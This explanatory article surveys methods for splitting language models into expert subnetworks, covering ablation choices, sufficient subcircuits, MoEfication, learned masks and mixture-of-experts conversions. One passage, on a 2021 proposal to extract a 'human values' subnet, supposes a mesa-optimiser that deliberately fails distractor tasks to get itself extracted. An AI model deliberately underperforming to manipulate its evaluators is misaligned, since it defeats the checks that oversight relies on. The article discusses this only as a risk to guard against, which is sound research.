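# Decomposing a Large Neural Network into Expert Subnetworks: Methods and Assumptions

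## What it means to split a network into experts

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the function's outputs fit a body of examples. Most research on splitting networks uses large language models, which predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Such a model uses the same billions of weights to translate, close brackets in computer code and recall capital cities. Decomposing the model into experts means finding smaller networks inside it that can each do one of these jobs well enough alone.

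Researchers disagree about whether an ordinary trained network contains such experts, and about what they would consist of. Some look for groups of neurons, some for a small circuit behind each task, and some for components of the weights. Others hold that experts exist only where training has created them. Much depends on how "part", "task" and "sufficient" are defined, since a loose definition of any of them can make almost any network look divisible.

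### The parts, and how to switch them off

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer every token has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, write one layer as

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_h \Delta_h(x_i) + \Delta_{\text{mlp}}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x_i$ is the stream that enters layer $i$, $\Delta_h$ is the contribution of attention head $h$, and $\Delta_{\text{mlp}}$ is the contribution of the feed-forward layer (MLP), which acts on the stream after the heads have added their contributions. An attention head moves information between tokens by giving each earlier token a weight and copying over a weighted mix of their information. The feed-forward layer handles each token separately and consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream's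 entries and applies a simple nonlinear function to get a single number, called its activation. It then multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the stream.

Every contribution is one term in a sum, so a researcher can remove a term and still run the network. The terms may be whole heads, single neurons, or edges. An edge carries the output of one component to one later component. GPT-2, a small language model, has about 32,500 edges in the scheme that Chen and colleagues use.

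Removing a part is called ablation, and it has three common forms. Zero ablation replaces the part's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the part's average output over some set of inputs. Resample ablation, or patching, replaces it with the part's output on a different input. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on every statement and 7 on every question. Zero ablation removes both the constant 5 and the difference of 2. Mean ablation over an equal mix of the two sets the neuron to 6, and resampling sets it to 5 or 7 at random. With mean or resample ablation, the rest of the network still gets roughly its usual input and loses only the neuron's information about whether the text is a question.

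The choice of ablation changes what a subnetwork has to do to pass. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that mean and resample ablation delete what varies across the inputs and preserve what is constant, so the kept parts may not have to supply general grammar, as they must under zero ablation. Zeros can also disturb parts that do matter. As *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains, all components share one residual stream, so zeroing an irrelevant one can give later components an input unlike anything they normally receive. Zero ablation can therefore lead to larger circuits. When Chen and colleagues ran one circuit-finding method on one task at one threshold, the circuits averaged 353 edges with activations patched in from other inputs and 2,195 with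 zeros.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls resampling probably the most principled option, because it inserts only activations that the network really produces. Mean ablation can leak information about the prompt it is applied to. Researchers often average separately at each position in the text, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes that if one prompt is longer than all the others, the "average" at its last position is that prompt's own activation.

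### Tasks, masks and sufficient subcircuits

A task here is a distribution of inputs and a measure of how well the network does on them. In the most studied example, indirect object identification, the network should continue a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom handed the menu to" with "Anna". The distribution is a set of sentence templates filled with random names, and the measure may be accuracy or the gap between the two names' scores.

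A mask $m$ is a list of numbers, one per part, with 1 for a part that stays and 0 for a part that the researcher ablates. Write $L_T(m)$ for the loss (the average error) on task $T$ of the network under mask $m$, and $L_T(\mathbf{1})$ for the loss of the full network. A subcircuit is sufficient if its loss stays within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the full network's, and the search for the smallest one is

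$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_T(m) \le L_T(\mathbf{1}) + \varepsilon$$

The goal is to find the mask with the fewest ones that reduces performance by no more than $\varepsilon$. With $n$ parts there are $2^n$ masks, which is 1,024 for ten neurons but far too many to test for 32,500 edges. Researchers therefore rank parts by estimated importance or learn the mask by gradient descent.

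The tolerance is a free choice, and papers set it differently. Chen and colleagues define it as a permitted drop in accuracy. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, look for the smallest circuit that reaches a fixed loss, 0.15 by default, regardless of the full network's loss. *GKnow* (2026), a study of how language models handle gender, accepts a circuit that recovers 80% of the original performance. A reported size is therefore hard to interpret without its tolerance and form of ablation.

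Sufficiency is also different from necessity. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures sufficiency as accuracy when information about the input flows only through the circuit, and tests necessity by ablating the circuit and running everything else. If the rest of the network still does the task, the circuit was just one of the ways the network could do it.

### Three claims of rising strength

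People who say that a network "contains experts" may mean any of the following:

1. One given task has a small sufficient subcircuit.
2. Many tasks each have one, and these subcircuits may overlap.
3. The whole network divides into experts that share no parts, a disjoint factorisation.

Published circuits support the first two, weaker claims. In the models of 7 and 8 billion weights that *GKnow* covers, a circuit of 10,000 edges contains under 1% of all edges. *Finding transformer circuits with edge pruning* reports two proportionally smaller circuits for a single task, one found when the task was posed with an instruction and the other when it was posed with worked examples. Each contains 0.04% of the model's edges, and 62.7% of the edges in the sparser circuit also appear in the other. Neither result bears on the third claim, which can fail even when the first two hold exactly.

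For example, suppose a network of ten neurons has two tasks: choosing the verb that agrees with a subject ("is" or "are"), and choosing the pronoun that refers back to that subject ("he", "she", "it" or "they").

| Neurons | What they compute | Verb task | Pronoun task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | the verb form, given the subject's number | needed | not needed |
| 3, 4 | whether the subject is singular or plural | needed | needed |
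| 5, 6, 7 | the pronoun, given number and gender | not needed | needed |
| 8, 9, 10 | something unrelated | not needed | not needed |

Let the full network have a loss of 0.10 on each task, and let the tolerance be 0.05. Suppose further that ablating any needed neuron raises the loss by at least 0.30, whatever else stays, and that ablating the others changes nothing. The smallest sufficient masks are then (1,1,1,1,0,0,0,0,0,0) for the verb and (0,0,1,1,1,1,1,0,0,0) for the pronoun. Each task has its own subcircuit, of four and five neurons, so the first two claims hold. The usual measure of overlap, the Jaccard index, divides the number of shared parts by the number that appear in either subcircuit:

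$$\frac{|\{3,4\}|}{|\{1,2,3,4,5,6,7\}|} = \frac{2}{7} \approx 0.29$$

The third claim fails because every subnetwork sufficient for either the verb or the pronoun contains neurons 3 and 4, so no two of them are disjoint. If the verb expert gets both neurons, the pronoun expert's loss is at least 0.40, above the permitted 0.15. An engineer could copy neurons 3 and 4 into both experts, which could then run separately using nine neurons in total instead of the original seven. This would produce two working narrow models, but it would not show that the original network was divided.

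Overlap figures also depend on the denominator. In the example, the overlap is 2/4, or 50%, of the smaller subcircuit. The 62.7% in the edge-pruning result is also a share of the smaller subcircuit, and corresponds to a Jaccard index of at most 0.46.

### Why people want such splits

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) gives the practical case for splitting a network. A coding assistant does not need to know Roman history or recipes, and a smaller network with only the coding skill would be cheaper to run. It might also be safer, with fewer dangerous capabilities and with properties that are easier to verify. The first claim is enough for this purpose, because whoever extracts a narrow model does not care what else the extracted parts were doing.

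Removing an unwanted ability is harder, because the rest of the network has to keep working. In the ten-neuron example, ablating neurons 5, 6 and 7 destroys the pronoun task and leaves the verb task intact, whereas ablating the whole pronoun subcircuit destroys both. But ablating only those three neurons leaves part of the pronoun subcircuit, neurons 3 and 4, in place. Real attempts at removal often have a related problem. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it from the network.

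Inspection is the third motive, and it has a long-standing place in work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. In 2021 Quintin Pope took up a suggestion that a powerful but unaligned model might contain a "human values" subnet, which researchers could locate and use in specifying a good objective. Pope's post, *Proposal method of locating useful subnets in large models*, sets out a general procedure for extracting the subnet for any task $T$. An extractor model receives the large model's weights and a dataset for $T$, and selects a subnet $S$. The subnet then goes inside an "assister model", between randomly initialised layers and behind a pretrained encoder that supplies it with generic features. The assister is fine-tuned on $T$ and, for comparison, on distractor datasets $D_1, \dots, D_n$. Reinforcement learning trains the extractor on the reward

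$$R = P(T) - a \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(D_i) - b\,|S|$$

where $P$ is the assister's performance after fine-tuning, $|S|$ is the size of the subnet, and $a$ and $b$ set the weight of the two penalties. The distractor term is there to reject subnets that help with learning anything at all. The size term reflects Pope's expectation that small subnets are easier to analyse and less likely to carry along risky material, such as a mesa-optimiser (a learned component that pursues an objective of its own). After practice on many tasks, the extractor would get a dataset that requires a model of human values.

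The proposal included no experiment, and it is looser than the definition of sufficiency above because fine-tuning can teach the new layers some of the task. It also leans towards the third claim. With the pronoun task as a distractor, neurons 3 and 4 would raise both the first term of the reward and the penalty, so for a large enough $a$ the extractor would earn a higher reward by leaving them out, even though the verb task needs them. Pope had a different concern, that a mesa-optimiser might get itself extracted by doing well on $T$ and deliberately failing the distractors. The suggested remedy is to check whether subnets for different tasks share weights, and to reward the extractor for diversity. But shared weights are suspicious only if subnets without a mesa-optimiser would share few of them.

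### What a split takes for granted

The ten-neuron example works because it was built to satisfy five assumptions. In a real network each of them is open to doubt.

1. Only part of the network matters for a given input. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ablated the weakest 92.2% of expert-layer neuron activations on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. (The model is a mixture of experts: its layers hold many separate blocks, of which a router activates a few per token.) The neurons that survive can differ from one pass to the next, however, so a task made up of many inputs may still need a large set.
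2. The task has a clear boundary. *GKnow* found that a circuit selected for predicting gender from stereotypes did better at predicting gender from pronouns than the circuit selected for that very task. Either the selection was poor or the line between the two tasks was one that the network does not draw.
3. The chosen units are the right ones. A mask over neurons can separate two skills only if the skills differ in the neurons they use.
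4. Ablating the rest is neutral. Besides the trouble with zeros, networks show self-repair, in which a later component takes over when an important one is gone, and this can make the lost part look dispensable. Gao and colleagues, who rely on mean ablation, call it an imperfect measure of faithfulness.
5. The answer is unique. Chen and colleagues found two circuits in GPT-2 that both do indirect object identification with 100% accuracy and have a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%. "Minimal" is itself ambiguous, with four senses in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) alone.

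The main reason to doubt the third assumption is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input such as "the subject is plural". For instance, three features can share two neurons if they point in the directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which are 120 degrees apart. The network recovers a feature by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching component of the feature's direction, adding the products, and replacing a negative sum with zero. When only one feature is active, the result is 1 for that feature and 0 for the other two. When two are active, the result for each is ½ instead of 1. Superposition is therefore worthwhile when features are rarely active together.

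No mask over the neurons in such a network can keep the second feature and remove the third, even though the network represents them separately. If we keep only the first neuron, the readouts for both features are ¼ whenever either is active, so the two are indistinguishable. Both features remain at ¾ strength if we keep only the second neuron.

Superposition is a hypothesis meant to explain polysemanticity, the observation that many neurons fire on several unrelated concepts. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. Researchers now dispute how common such neurons are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal research essay, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition, and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately.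 In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, though they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. If these results hold up, neurons are better units than most researchers had assumed. The third claim would still be open, because a neuron with one simple job can serve many tasks, as neurons 3 and 4 do in the example.

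## The view that trained networks already contain groups of expert neurons

A neuron whose activation is zero on an input has no effect on the network's output for that input. In some trained transformers, nearly all feed-forward neurons have zero activation on any given input. *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) found that in a 700-million-weight version of T5, a family of language models from Google, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of these neurons. If neurons that fire together on one input usually do so on others, a researcher could sort them into groups after training and run only the groups needed for each input. The groups would then serve as experts, even though the network wasn't designed to have any.

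The best argument for the view is that this sparsity comes from training, since an untrained network activates about half of its neurons. Larger models are also sparser. Before any fine-tuning, the average input activated 4.2% of the neurons in the smallest T5 model that Zhang and colleagues measured (60 million weights) and 1.5% in the largest (3 billion). Regrouping the neurons in a feed-forward layer does not change its output, because the layer adds up their contributions and the order of a sum does not matter.

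### Building experts out of a finished network

T5's feed-forward layers use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer with $d$ neurons computes

$$F(x) = c + \sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j(x)\, v_j, \qquad h_j(x) = \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

where $w_j$ holds neuron $j$'s input weights, $h_j$ is its activation, $v_j$ is the vector it adds to the residual stream, and $b_j$ and $c$ are constants. MoEfication divides the $d$ neurons into experts of equal size, since equal blocks are easier to compute in parallel. With 32 neurons per expert, each layer of the 700-million-weight model has 128 experts.

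Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of deciding which neurons belong together. One clusters the input weights, on the reasoning that neurons with similar $w_j$ respond to similar inputs. The clustering algorithm, balanced k-means, alternates between assigning neurons to nearby cluster centres and moving each centre to the average of its neurons, while keeping the clusters equal in size. The other method looks at what the neurons do on the training data. It gives each pair of neurons a co-activation score,

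$$s(n,m) = \sum_{x} h_n(x)\, h_m(x)$$

which grows only on inputs where both fire. The scores define a graph with neurons as its nodes, and a standard algorithm cuts this graph into equal parts while severing as few strong links as possible.

The converted layer also needs a router, because computing every neuron to find which ones fire would eliminate the saving. The best router was a small two-layer network that takes $x$ as input and predicts the sum of activations inside each expert. The model then runs only the experts with the highest predicted sums. Training one router took several minutes on a single GPU and left the original weights unchanged.

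The researchers tested models they had already fine-tuned on a single task: judging the sentiment of a sentence, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, or answering reading-comprehension questions. Converted T5 models with 60 million to 3 billion weights kept over 95% of their original performance while using 10 to 30% of their feed-forward parameters. When using 25% of those parameters, the 700-million-weight model ran about twice as fast on an ordinary processor. The accuracies below are for that model with 20% of its neurons selected.

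| How neurons were grouped | How experts were chosen | Sentiment | Entailment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original model | all neurons run | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| co-activation graph | learned router | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| input-weight clusters | learned router | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
| arbitrarily | learned router | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| arbitrarily | from the true activations | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |

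The last row weakens the usual interpretation of this result. Its groups are arbitrary, but the selection uses the actual activations instead of a prediction, and the model loses at most 2.2 points. High performance with few experts therefore does not require meaningful groups, and may require only that few neurons matter on each input. The four-point gap on reading between arbitrary and co-activation groups indicates that good grouping makes routing easier, but that is a weaker claim than the paper's subtitle, that feed-forward layers "are Mixtures of Experts".

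### Do the groups have functions?

Several of the same researchers took up this question two years later in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). They defined 576 narrow abilities, each a yes-or-no classification. Of these, 529 involved deciding which of two senses a word had in a sentence, 39 involved judging whether a factual statement of some type was correct, and eight came from standard language-understanding tasks. For every neuron and every ability, they recorded the neuron's highest activation in each text and measured how well that number separated positive from negative examples. They counted the top 1% of neurons in a layer as specialised in that ability.

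They then used MoEfication to divide each layer of T5 into 16 experts and looked for experts with more specialised neurons than expected by chance (p < 0.001). For the eight tasks, 12% of the experts passed this test, against 0.7% when the researchers divided the same trained network at random. For factual knowledge the figures were 21% and 6%. The difference was smaller for word senses, at 34% against 25%. These results are evidence that neurons are grouped by function, since the random division controls for the tendency of related abilities to rely on the same neurons. But the groups are far from exclusive, and the study also found neurons that did well on both factual and task abilities.

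To test whether the experts mattered, the researchers divided T5's layers more finely, into 96 experts each, and ranked the experts by how well their neurons predicted the answers on four datasets. Adding random noise to the top 10% in the last four layers, about 3% of all the experts in the model, cut average accuracy by nearly 30%, to the level of random guessing. Above a certain amount of noise, perturbing whole experts hurt performance more than perturbing the same number of individually selected neurons, which suggests that neurons within an expert work together.

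However, accuracy collapsed on five other datasets as well as the four used for the ranking. The noise had disrupted neurons that many classification tasks rely on, rather than experts in one task. Evidence for separate experts would be a double dissociation, in which disturbing one group of neurons harms only task A and disturbing another harms only task B.

In a milder experiment, Zhang and colleagues used Switch Transformer, which was trained as a mixture of experts. They restricted its last four layers to certain experts and then fine-tuned the model. Its average score on seven tasks was 74.5 with only the experts specialised in the task, 72.8 with the same number of unspecialised experts, and 73.2 with no restriction. The specialised experts helped, but the fine-tuned model scored almost as well without them.

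The study also tracked both kinds of model through pretraining. The ranking of experts by ability had largely settled after about 15% of the training steps, while the ranking of individual neurons took about 75%. The study concludes that a transformer first forms a coarse modular structure and then fills in the detail. Some of the difference could arise because averages over many neurons are steadier than single neurons, but randomly composed groups settled later than the real ones. For T5, the groups came from the final network, so the result concerns when those groups acquired their roles and does not show that they could have been identified in the early network.

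Work on fine-tuning gives independent support for the grouping. *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Huang and Fu, 2023) split one or two late layers of BERT-Large, a 340-million-weight model, into 64 experts by clustering input weights, and activated only the best-matching experts during fine-tuning. The average score on eight tasks rose to 85.1, from 84.4 with ordinary fine-tuning. On six of the tasks, the same procedure was also tried with random groups, and it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Merging the experts back into a normal layer afterwards kept nearly all of the gain, so the grouping improved what the model learned during fine-tuning and was not needed afterwards. However, converting every second layer of the larger GPT2-XL brought the average slightly below that of the standard model.

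### Activations that are small but not zero

All the T5 results depend on ReLU's exact zeros. BERT uses a smoother function, GELU, which turns an input of −1 into about −0.16 instead of 0. To convert BERT, Zhang and colleagues first replaced GELU with ReLU and continued pretraining for 400 steps. This took little compute and lowered scores by less than half a point on two tasks, but it means the experts came from an altered network.

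Most current language models go further from ReLU and use gated layers. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, $g$ and $u$, and its activation is

$$\text{Swish}(g)\cdot u, \qquad \text{Swish}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

Whether a neuron is inactive is now a matter of degree, and the gate alone does not determine it. A neuron with $g=-1$ and $u=10$ has an activation of about −2.7, while one with $g=2$ and $u=0.5$ has only 0.9, even though its gate is much further open. Anyone who wants to drop inactive neurons therefore has to choose a threshold and accept some error.

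The error can be modest. In *ExpertWeaver*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept only the half of the neurons with the largest gate values for each token. The average score on five tests fell from 75.2 to 72.9 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 72.8 to 68.2 for Llama-3-8B. Tigges and colleagues found that ablating over 90% of the neuron activations in Qwen3.6's expert layers barely raised the loss, which also suggests that gated models remain approximately sparse. But both experiments selected neurons individually, whereas an expert has to be kept or dropped as a block, with whatever strong and weak neurons it contains.

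### Converting current language models

By 2024, researchers were applying the idea to larger language models with gated layers, mainly to reduce the computation needed to run them. In the simplest conversion, described in *MLPMoE* (Novikov, 2025), an "expert" is just a consecutive slice of a feed-forward layer. The method runs every slice and adds up the outputs, with no retraining. On a small synthetic test of an 8-billion-weight model, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) went from 1.0908 to 1.0906. This stability is expected because the sliced layer computes the same sum as the original, grouped differently. Novikov takes it as support for the idea that dense layers are latent mixtures of experts, but the result would be equally good for a network with random weights. The conversion also saves no computation, and it made text generation slower.

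ExpertWeaver runs a model on five examples from each of more than forty tasks and records how strongly each neuron's gate responds. Neurons that are highly active whatever the task go into a shared expert that always runs. Balanced k-means sorts the others into routed experts according to their activity across the examples. The size of the shared expert varies by layer because neurons in the middle layers are more specialised than those near the input and output. The router needs no training. It selects experts by scoring each one on how the token compares with the average of the gate weights of that expert's neurons.

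In *DOT-MoE*, by contrast, Bamba, Chavan and colleagues (2026), in *DOT-MoE*, let gradient descent decide the grouping. Every neuron $i$ has a learned affinity $A_{ie}$ for every expert $e$, and the method turns these affinities into a soft assignment

$$M_{ie} = p_i\, e^{A_{ie}/\tau}\, q_e, \qquad \sum_e M_{ie} = 1, \qquad \sum_i M_{ie} = s$$

where $s$ is the number of neurons per expert and $\tau$ controls how decisive the assignment is. Repeated rescaling finds the factors $p_i$ and $q_e$ that make each neuron's shares add up to one and each expert's total come to $s$. The method then rounds to a hard assignment, runs the model with it, and uses the soft version to compute gradients. The affinities and the router train together, so that the output stays close to the original model's, while the original weights remain frozen. For Llama-3-8B this took under three hours on eight GPUs.

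*Spectral-MoE* (Broveak, Kubicka and Tambe, 2026) kept this learned assignment but let the number of active experts vary across layers and tokens, while keeping the total per token fixed. With a quarter of the feed-forward experts active, its average accuracy was 4.2 points higher than that of the paper's own version of DOT-MoE. Compared with Bamba and colleagues' published scores, it gained only 1.3 and 2.5 points on two Llama models and nothing on Qwen2.5-7B.

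The results for Qwen2.5-7B show how much these conversions lower test scores. Comparisons between methods are rough because ExpertWeaver's averages cover five tests in its first row and eight in its second, while the averages for the other two methods both cover the same six.

| Method | Retraining of the model's own weights | Feed-forward share active | Original score | Converted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
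| ExpertWeaver | none | 75% | 75.2 | 67.0 |
| ExpertWeaver | 200 billion tokens | 25% | 72.5 | 63.5 |
| DOT-MoE | none | 50% | 80.6 | 72.3 |
| DOT-MoE | 1.2 billion tokens | 50% | 80.6 | 73.4 |
| DOT-MoE | none | 25% | 80.6 | 63.3 |
| DOT-MoE | 1.2 billion tokens | 25% | 80.6 | 67.2 |
| Spectral-MoE | none | 50% | 80.6 | 73.9 |
| Spectral-MoE | none | 25% | 80.6 | 63.3 |
| Spectral-MoE | none | 12.5% | 80.6 | 56.0 |

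Attention always runs in full, so running a quarter of the feed-forward neurons uses 44% of this model's parameters, and running half uses 62%. Bamba and colleagues say their method keeps 90% of performance with half the active parameters. That is roughly right for some settings, but Llama-2-7B kept 87% with 52% of its parameters active, even after retraining. The percentages also overstate how much performance every method keeps, because guessing would score about 37.5 on these six multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests. The converted Llama-2-7B kept about three quarters of the original's advantage over guessing.

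These losses are much larger than T5's at similar shares. The tests differ, and T5 had been fine-tuned for one task, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of gating. Still, the losses are some evidence that a modern general-purpose model does not divide cleanly into ready-made experts.

It is also doubtful that the learned groups existed before the method learned them. In one layer of Llama-2-7B, random groups reproduced the layer's output with 36 times the error of DOT-MoE's groups, so the choice of grouping matters. But late in one Spectral-MoE run, about 9% of the routed neurons were still changing expert at every training step, and they stopped only as the learning rate approached zero. Broveak and colleagues treat this switching as a problem for the router, which has to keep adapting to new groups. It may also mean that many groupings work about equally well, in which case the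 method is choosing a convenient grouping more than discovering an existing one.

### Few experts per token, many per task

Even a lossless conversion would leave the main question open. A router chooses experts for each token, whereas an expert subnetwork has to serve a whole task. Suppose a layer has eight experts and the router picks two per token. Two tasks, each with four kinds of token, might use them like this:

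| Kind of token | Experts used in task A | Experts used in task B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 5, 6 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | 7, 8 |
| **Share used per token** | 25% | 25% |
| **Share used by the whole task** | 25% | 100% |

Both tasks use two experts per token. But an engineer could delete the six experts that task A doesn't use and still do task A, while the same deletion would remove both experts for three of task B's four kinds of token. If $S_t$ is the set of experts used on token $t$, the whole task uses the union $\bigcup_t S_t$, which can contain anywhere from two experts to all eight. The union also grows quickly as a text gets longer. If the router picked two experts at random for each token, the chance that a given expert would go unused in a text of 20 tokens would be $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%.

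The union is an upper limit on what the task needs, because some of its experts may contribute little. Finding what the task actually needs means looking for a sufficient subcircuit, with one fixed set of experts for the whole task. The conversions above instead keep every neuron in memory and select experts again for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run the model but does not produce a smaller model for a single domain.

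The limited evidence places real networks between tasks A and B. *MoEfication* reports that in the smallest T5 model, converted for sentiment classification with 20% of its experts active, some experts ran on over 80% of inputs and others on fewer than 10%. The paper also found that permanently removing small weights badly hurt a larger T5 model, while selecting experts for each input did not. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance for one task.

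The best evidence for sparsity per task comes from Qiu and colleagues. After fine-tuning a model with experts, they deleted the experts that the router had rarely selected and used the same remaining ones for every token. Even with only one sixteenth of the experts left, the model still did better than one fine-tuned in the ordinary way. But they had converted only a few layers into experts, so the deletion left the rest of the network unchanged. Their map of expert use across eight tasks also gives mixed support. One expert was very active on two tasks and barely active on two others, while another was active on all eight.

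Such general-purpose neurons are the main obstacle to turning groups of neurons into a disjoint factorisation. Zhao and colleagues put them in a shared expert, which takes up 20% to 70% of a layer in their default settings without retraining. Every narrow model cut from such a network would need its own copy of the shared expert, just as both tasks needed neurons 3 and 4 in the ten-neuron example. Standard mixture-of-experts models also share experts across domains, and projects such as EMO try to separate the experts during training rather than afterwards.

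## The view that each task has its own small sufficient subcircuit

Another line of research selects parts of a trained network for each task rather than for each token. The researcher looks for the smallest set of parts that can still perform the task, and uses that set for every input. Subcircuits for different tasks may overlap, as the verb and pronoun subcircuits do in the ten-neuron example, so this view requires a weaker assumption about the network than a disjoint factorisation does.

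The view doesn't assume that parts group together in any particular way, so a subcircuit can consist of single weights or connections scattered over many layers. There are far too many possible masks to test them all, so the two main search methods are learning the mask by gradient descent and removing parts in order of their measured or estimated importance.

### Learning a mask by gradient descent

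The network's weights stay frozen. Each part $i$ gets a score $s_i$, which can be any real number, and a gate

$$g_i = \sigma(\beta s_i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta s_i}}$$

which lies between 0 and 1. If $z_i$ is the part's normal activation and $\tilde z_i$ its ablation value, the part passes on $g_i z_i + (1-g_i)\,\tilde z_i$. A fully open gate leaves the part alone and a closed gate ablates it. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to reduce

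$$L_T(g) + \lambda \sum_i g_i$$

which is the task error plus a penalty on size. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much a part must reduce the error to be worth keeping. After training, every part with a positive score gets a 1 in the final mask, and the others get a 0. This is the version in Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*. Their task error measures how far the masked network's outputs are from the full network's, so a good mask also reproduces the full network's mistakes.

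Suppose a network's output is the sum of three contributions, which on some input are 3, 1 and 0. Take zero ablation, $\beta = 1$, $\lambda = 1.5$, and a task error equal to the squared difference from the full output of 4. All scores start at 0, so every gate is at ½ and the output is 2. Opening gate $i$ changes the error at a rate of $-2(4-2) = -4$ times the part's contribution, and changes the penalty at a rate of 1.5. The gate itself moves ¼ as fast as its score. With a step size of 0.4, one update gives:

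| Part | Contribution | Slope of error | Slope of penalty | Total × ¼ | New score | New gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −12 | +1.5 | −2.625 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 1 | −4 | +1.5 | −0.625 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | +1.5 | +0.375 | −0.15 | 0.46 |

The output rises to 2.78 and the loss falls from 6.25 to 4.13. Part 2 gained in this step only because the output was still far too low. Once gate 1 is fully open, opening gate 2 can remove at most an error of 1, so gate 2 settles at ¼, where the two slopes cancel. Gate 2's score is then negative, so rounding removes part 2. The final mask (1,0,0) has a loss of 2.5, the lowest of all eight masks.

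Gates should end training close to 0 or 1, because the final mask must either keep a part or remove it. Partly open gates can also rescale the network's weights and so change the function it computes. Mondorf and colleagues raise $\beta$ during training, which pushes the gates towards 0 or 1. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) instead samples each gate as 1 with probability $\sigma(s_i)$ and as 0 otherwise, and computes gradients through a smooth substitute for the sampled value. Edge Pruning, the method of *Finding transformer circuits with edge pruning*, samples values from a range slightly wider than 0 to 1 and clips them to that interval, so many gates are exactly 0 or 1. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies sampled gates to the weights and connections of speech models simultaneously.

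If the size penalty is too weak, every mask keeps unnecessary parts, which makes tasks seem to share more than they do, and if it is too strong, masks lose parts that the task needs. Csordás and colleagues tune the penalty on the full set of tasks, raising it until performance starts to drop and then lowering it slightly.

### Removing parts by their effect

The alternative is to ablate parts and watch what happens. ACDC, an automated method from 2023, tests the edges one after another and removes each edge whose loss changes the output by less than a threshold. The number of tests grows with the number of edges, so the method is slow on large models. Attribution patching avoids the individual tests by estimating all the effects from gradients:

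$$\text{effect of ablating } i \;\approx\; (\tilde z_i - z_i)\cdot\frac{\partial L_T}{\partial z_i}$$

Each part's score is the change in its activation multiplied by the loss's sensitivity to that activation. Researchers usually then average the scores over all the examples and keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target, generally 80% of the full model's performance (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*).

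Ranking parts by the effect of ablating each one alone can fail when parts are redundant. If two parts supply the same information and the network needs only one of them, ablating either one changes nothing, so both rank at the bottom and are removed. A greedy search removes one, measures again and keeps the other. A learned mask can also handle this case, because each gate's gradient depends on how far the other gates are open.

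The Edge Pruning paper compared the three approaches on indirect object identification in GPT-2, using circuits that left out about 96.6% of the edges. The divergence in the table measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's. Guessing between the two names would score 0.69.

| Method | Divergence, 200 examples | Time | Divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
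| ACDC (greedy) | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | – |
| Attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning (learned mask) | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

At this size, only the learned mask did better than guessing. The gap was much smaller on easier tasks, such as a version of the same task with a single sentence template. Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits in two small transformers compiled from known programs, one of the few cases where researchers can check the answer. Engineers also use task masks to make models more efficient. In *Task-Aware Spectral Pruning* (2026), replacing five task masks with one general mask reduced retained performance by 4.4 points.

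### The 2020 experiments on specialisation and reuse

Csordás and colleagues used learned masks to test whether ordinary networks are modular. They say a network specialises if it uses different weights for very different functions, and reuses weights if it relies on the same ones each time it performs the same function. They masked individual weights because two functions can pass through the same neuron along different connections. They trusted the overlap between masks less than a performance test, because nobody knows how much overlap to expect between two functions. The test removes all the weights in one function's mask and measures what the network can still do.

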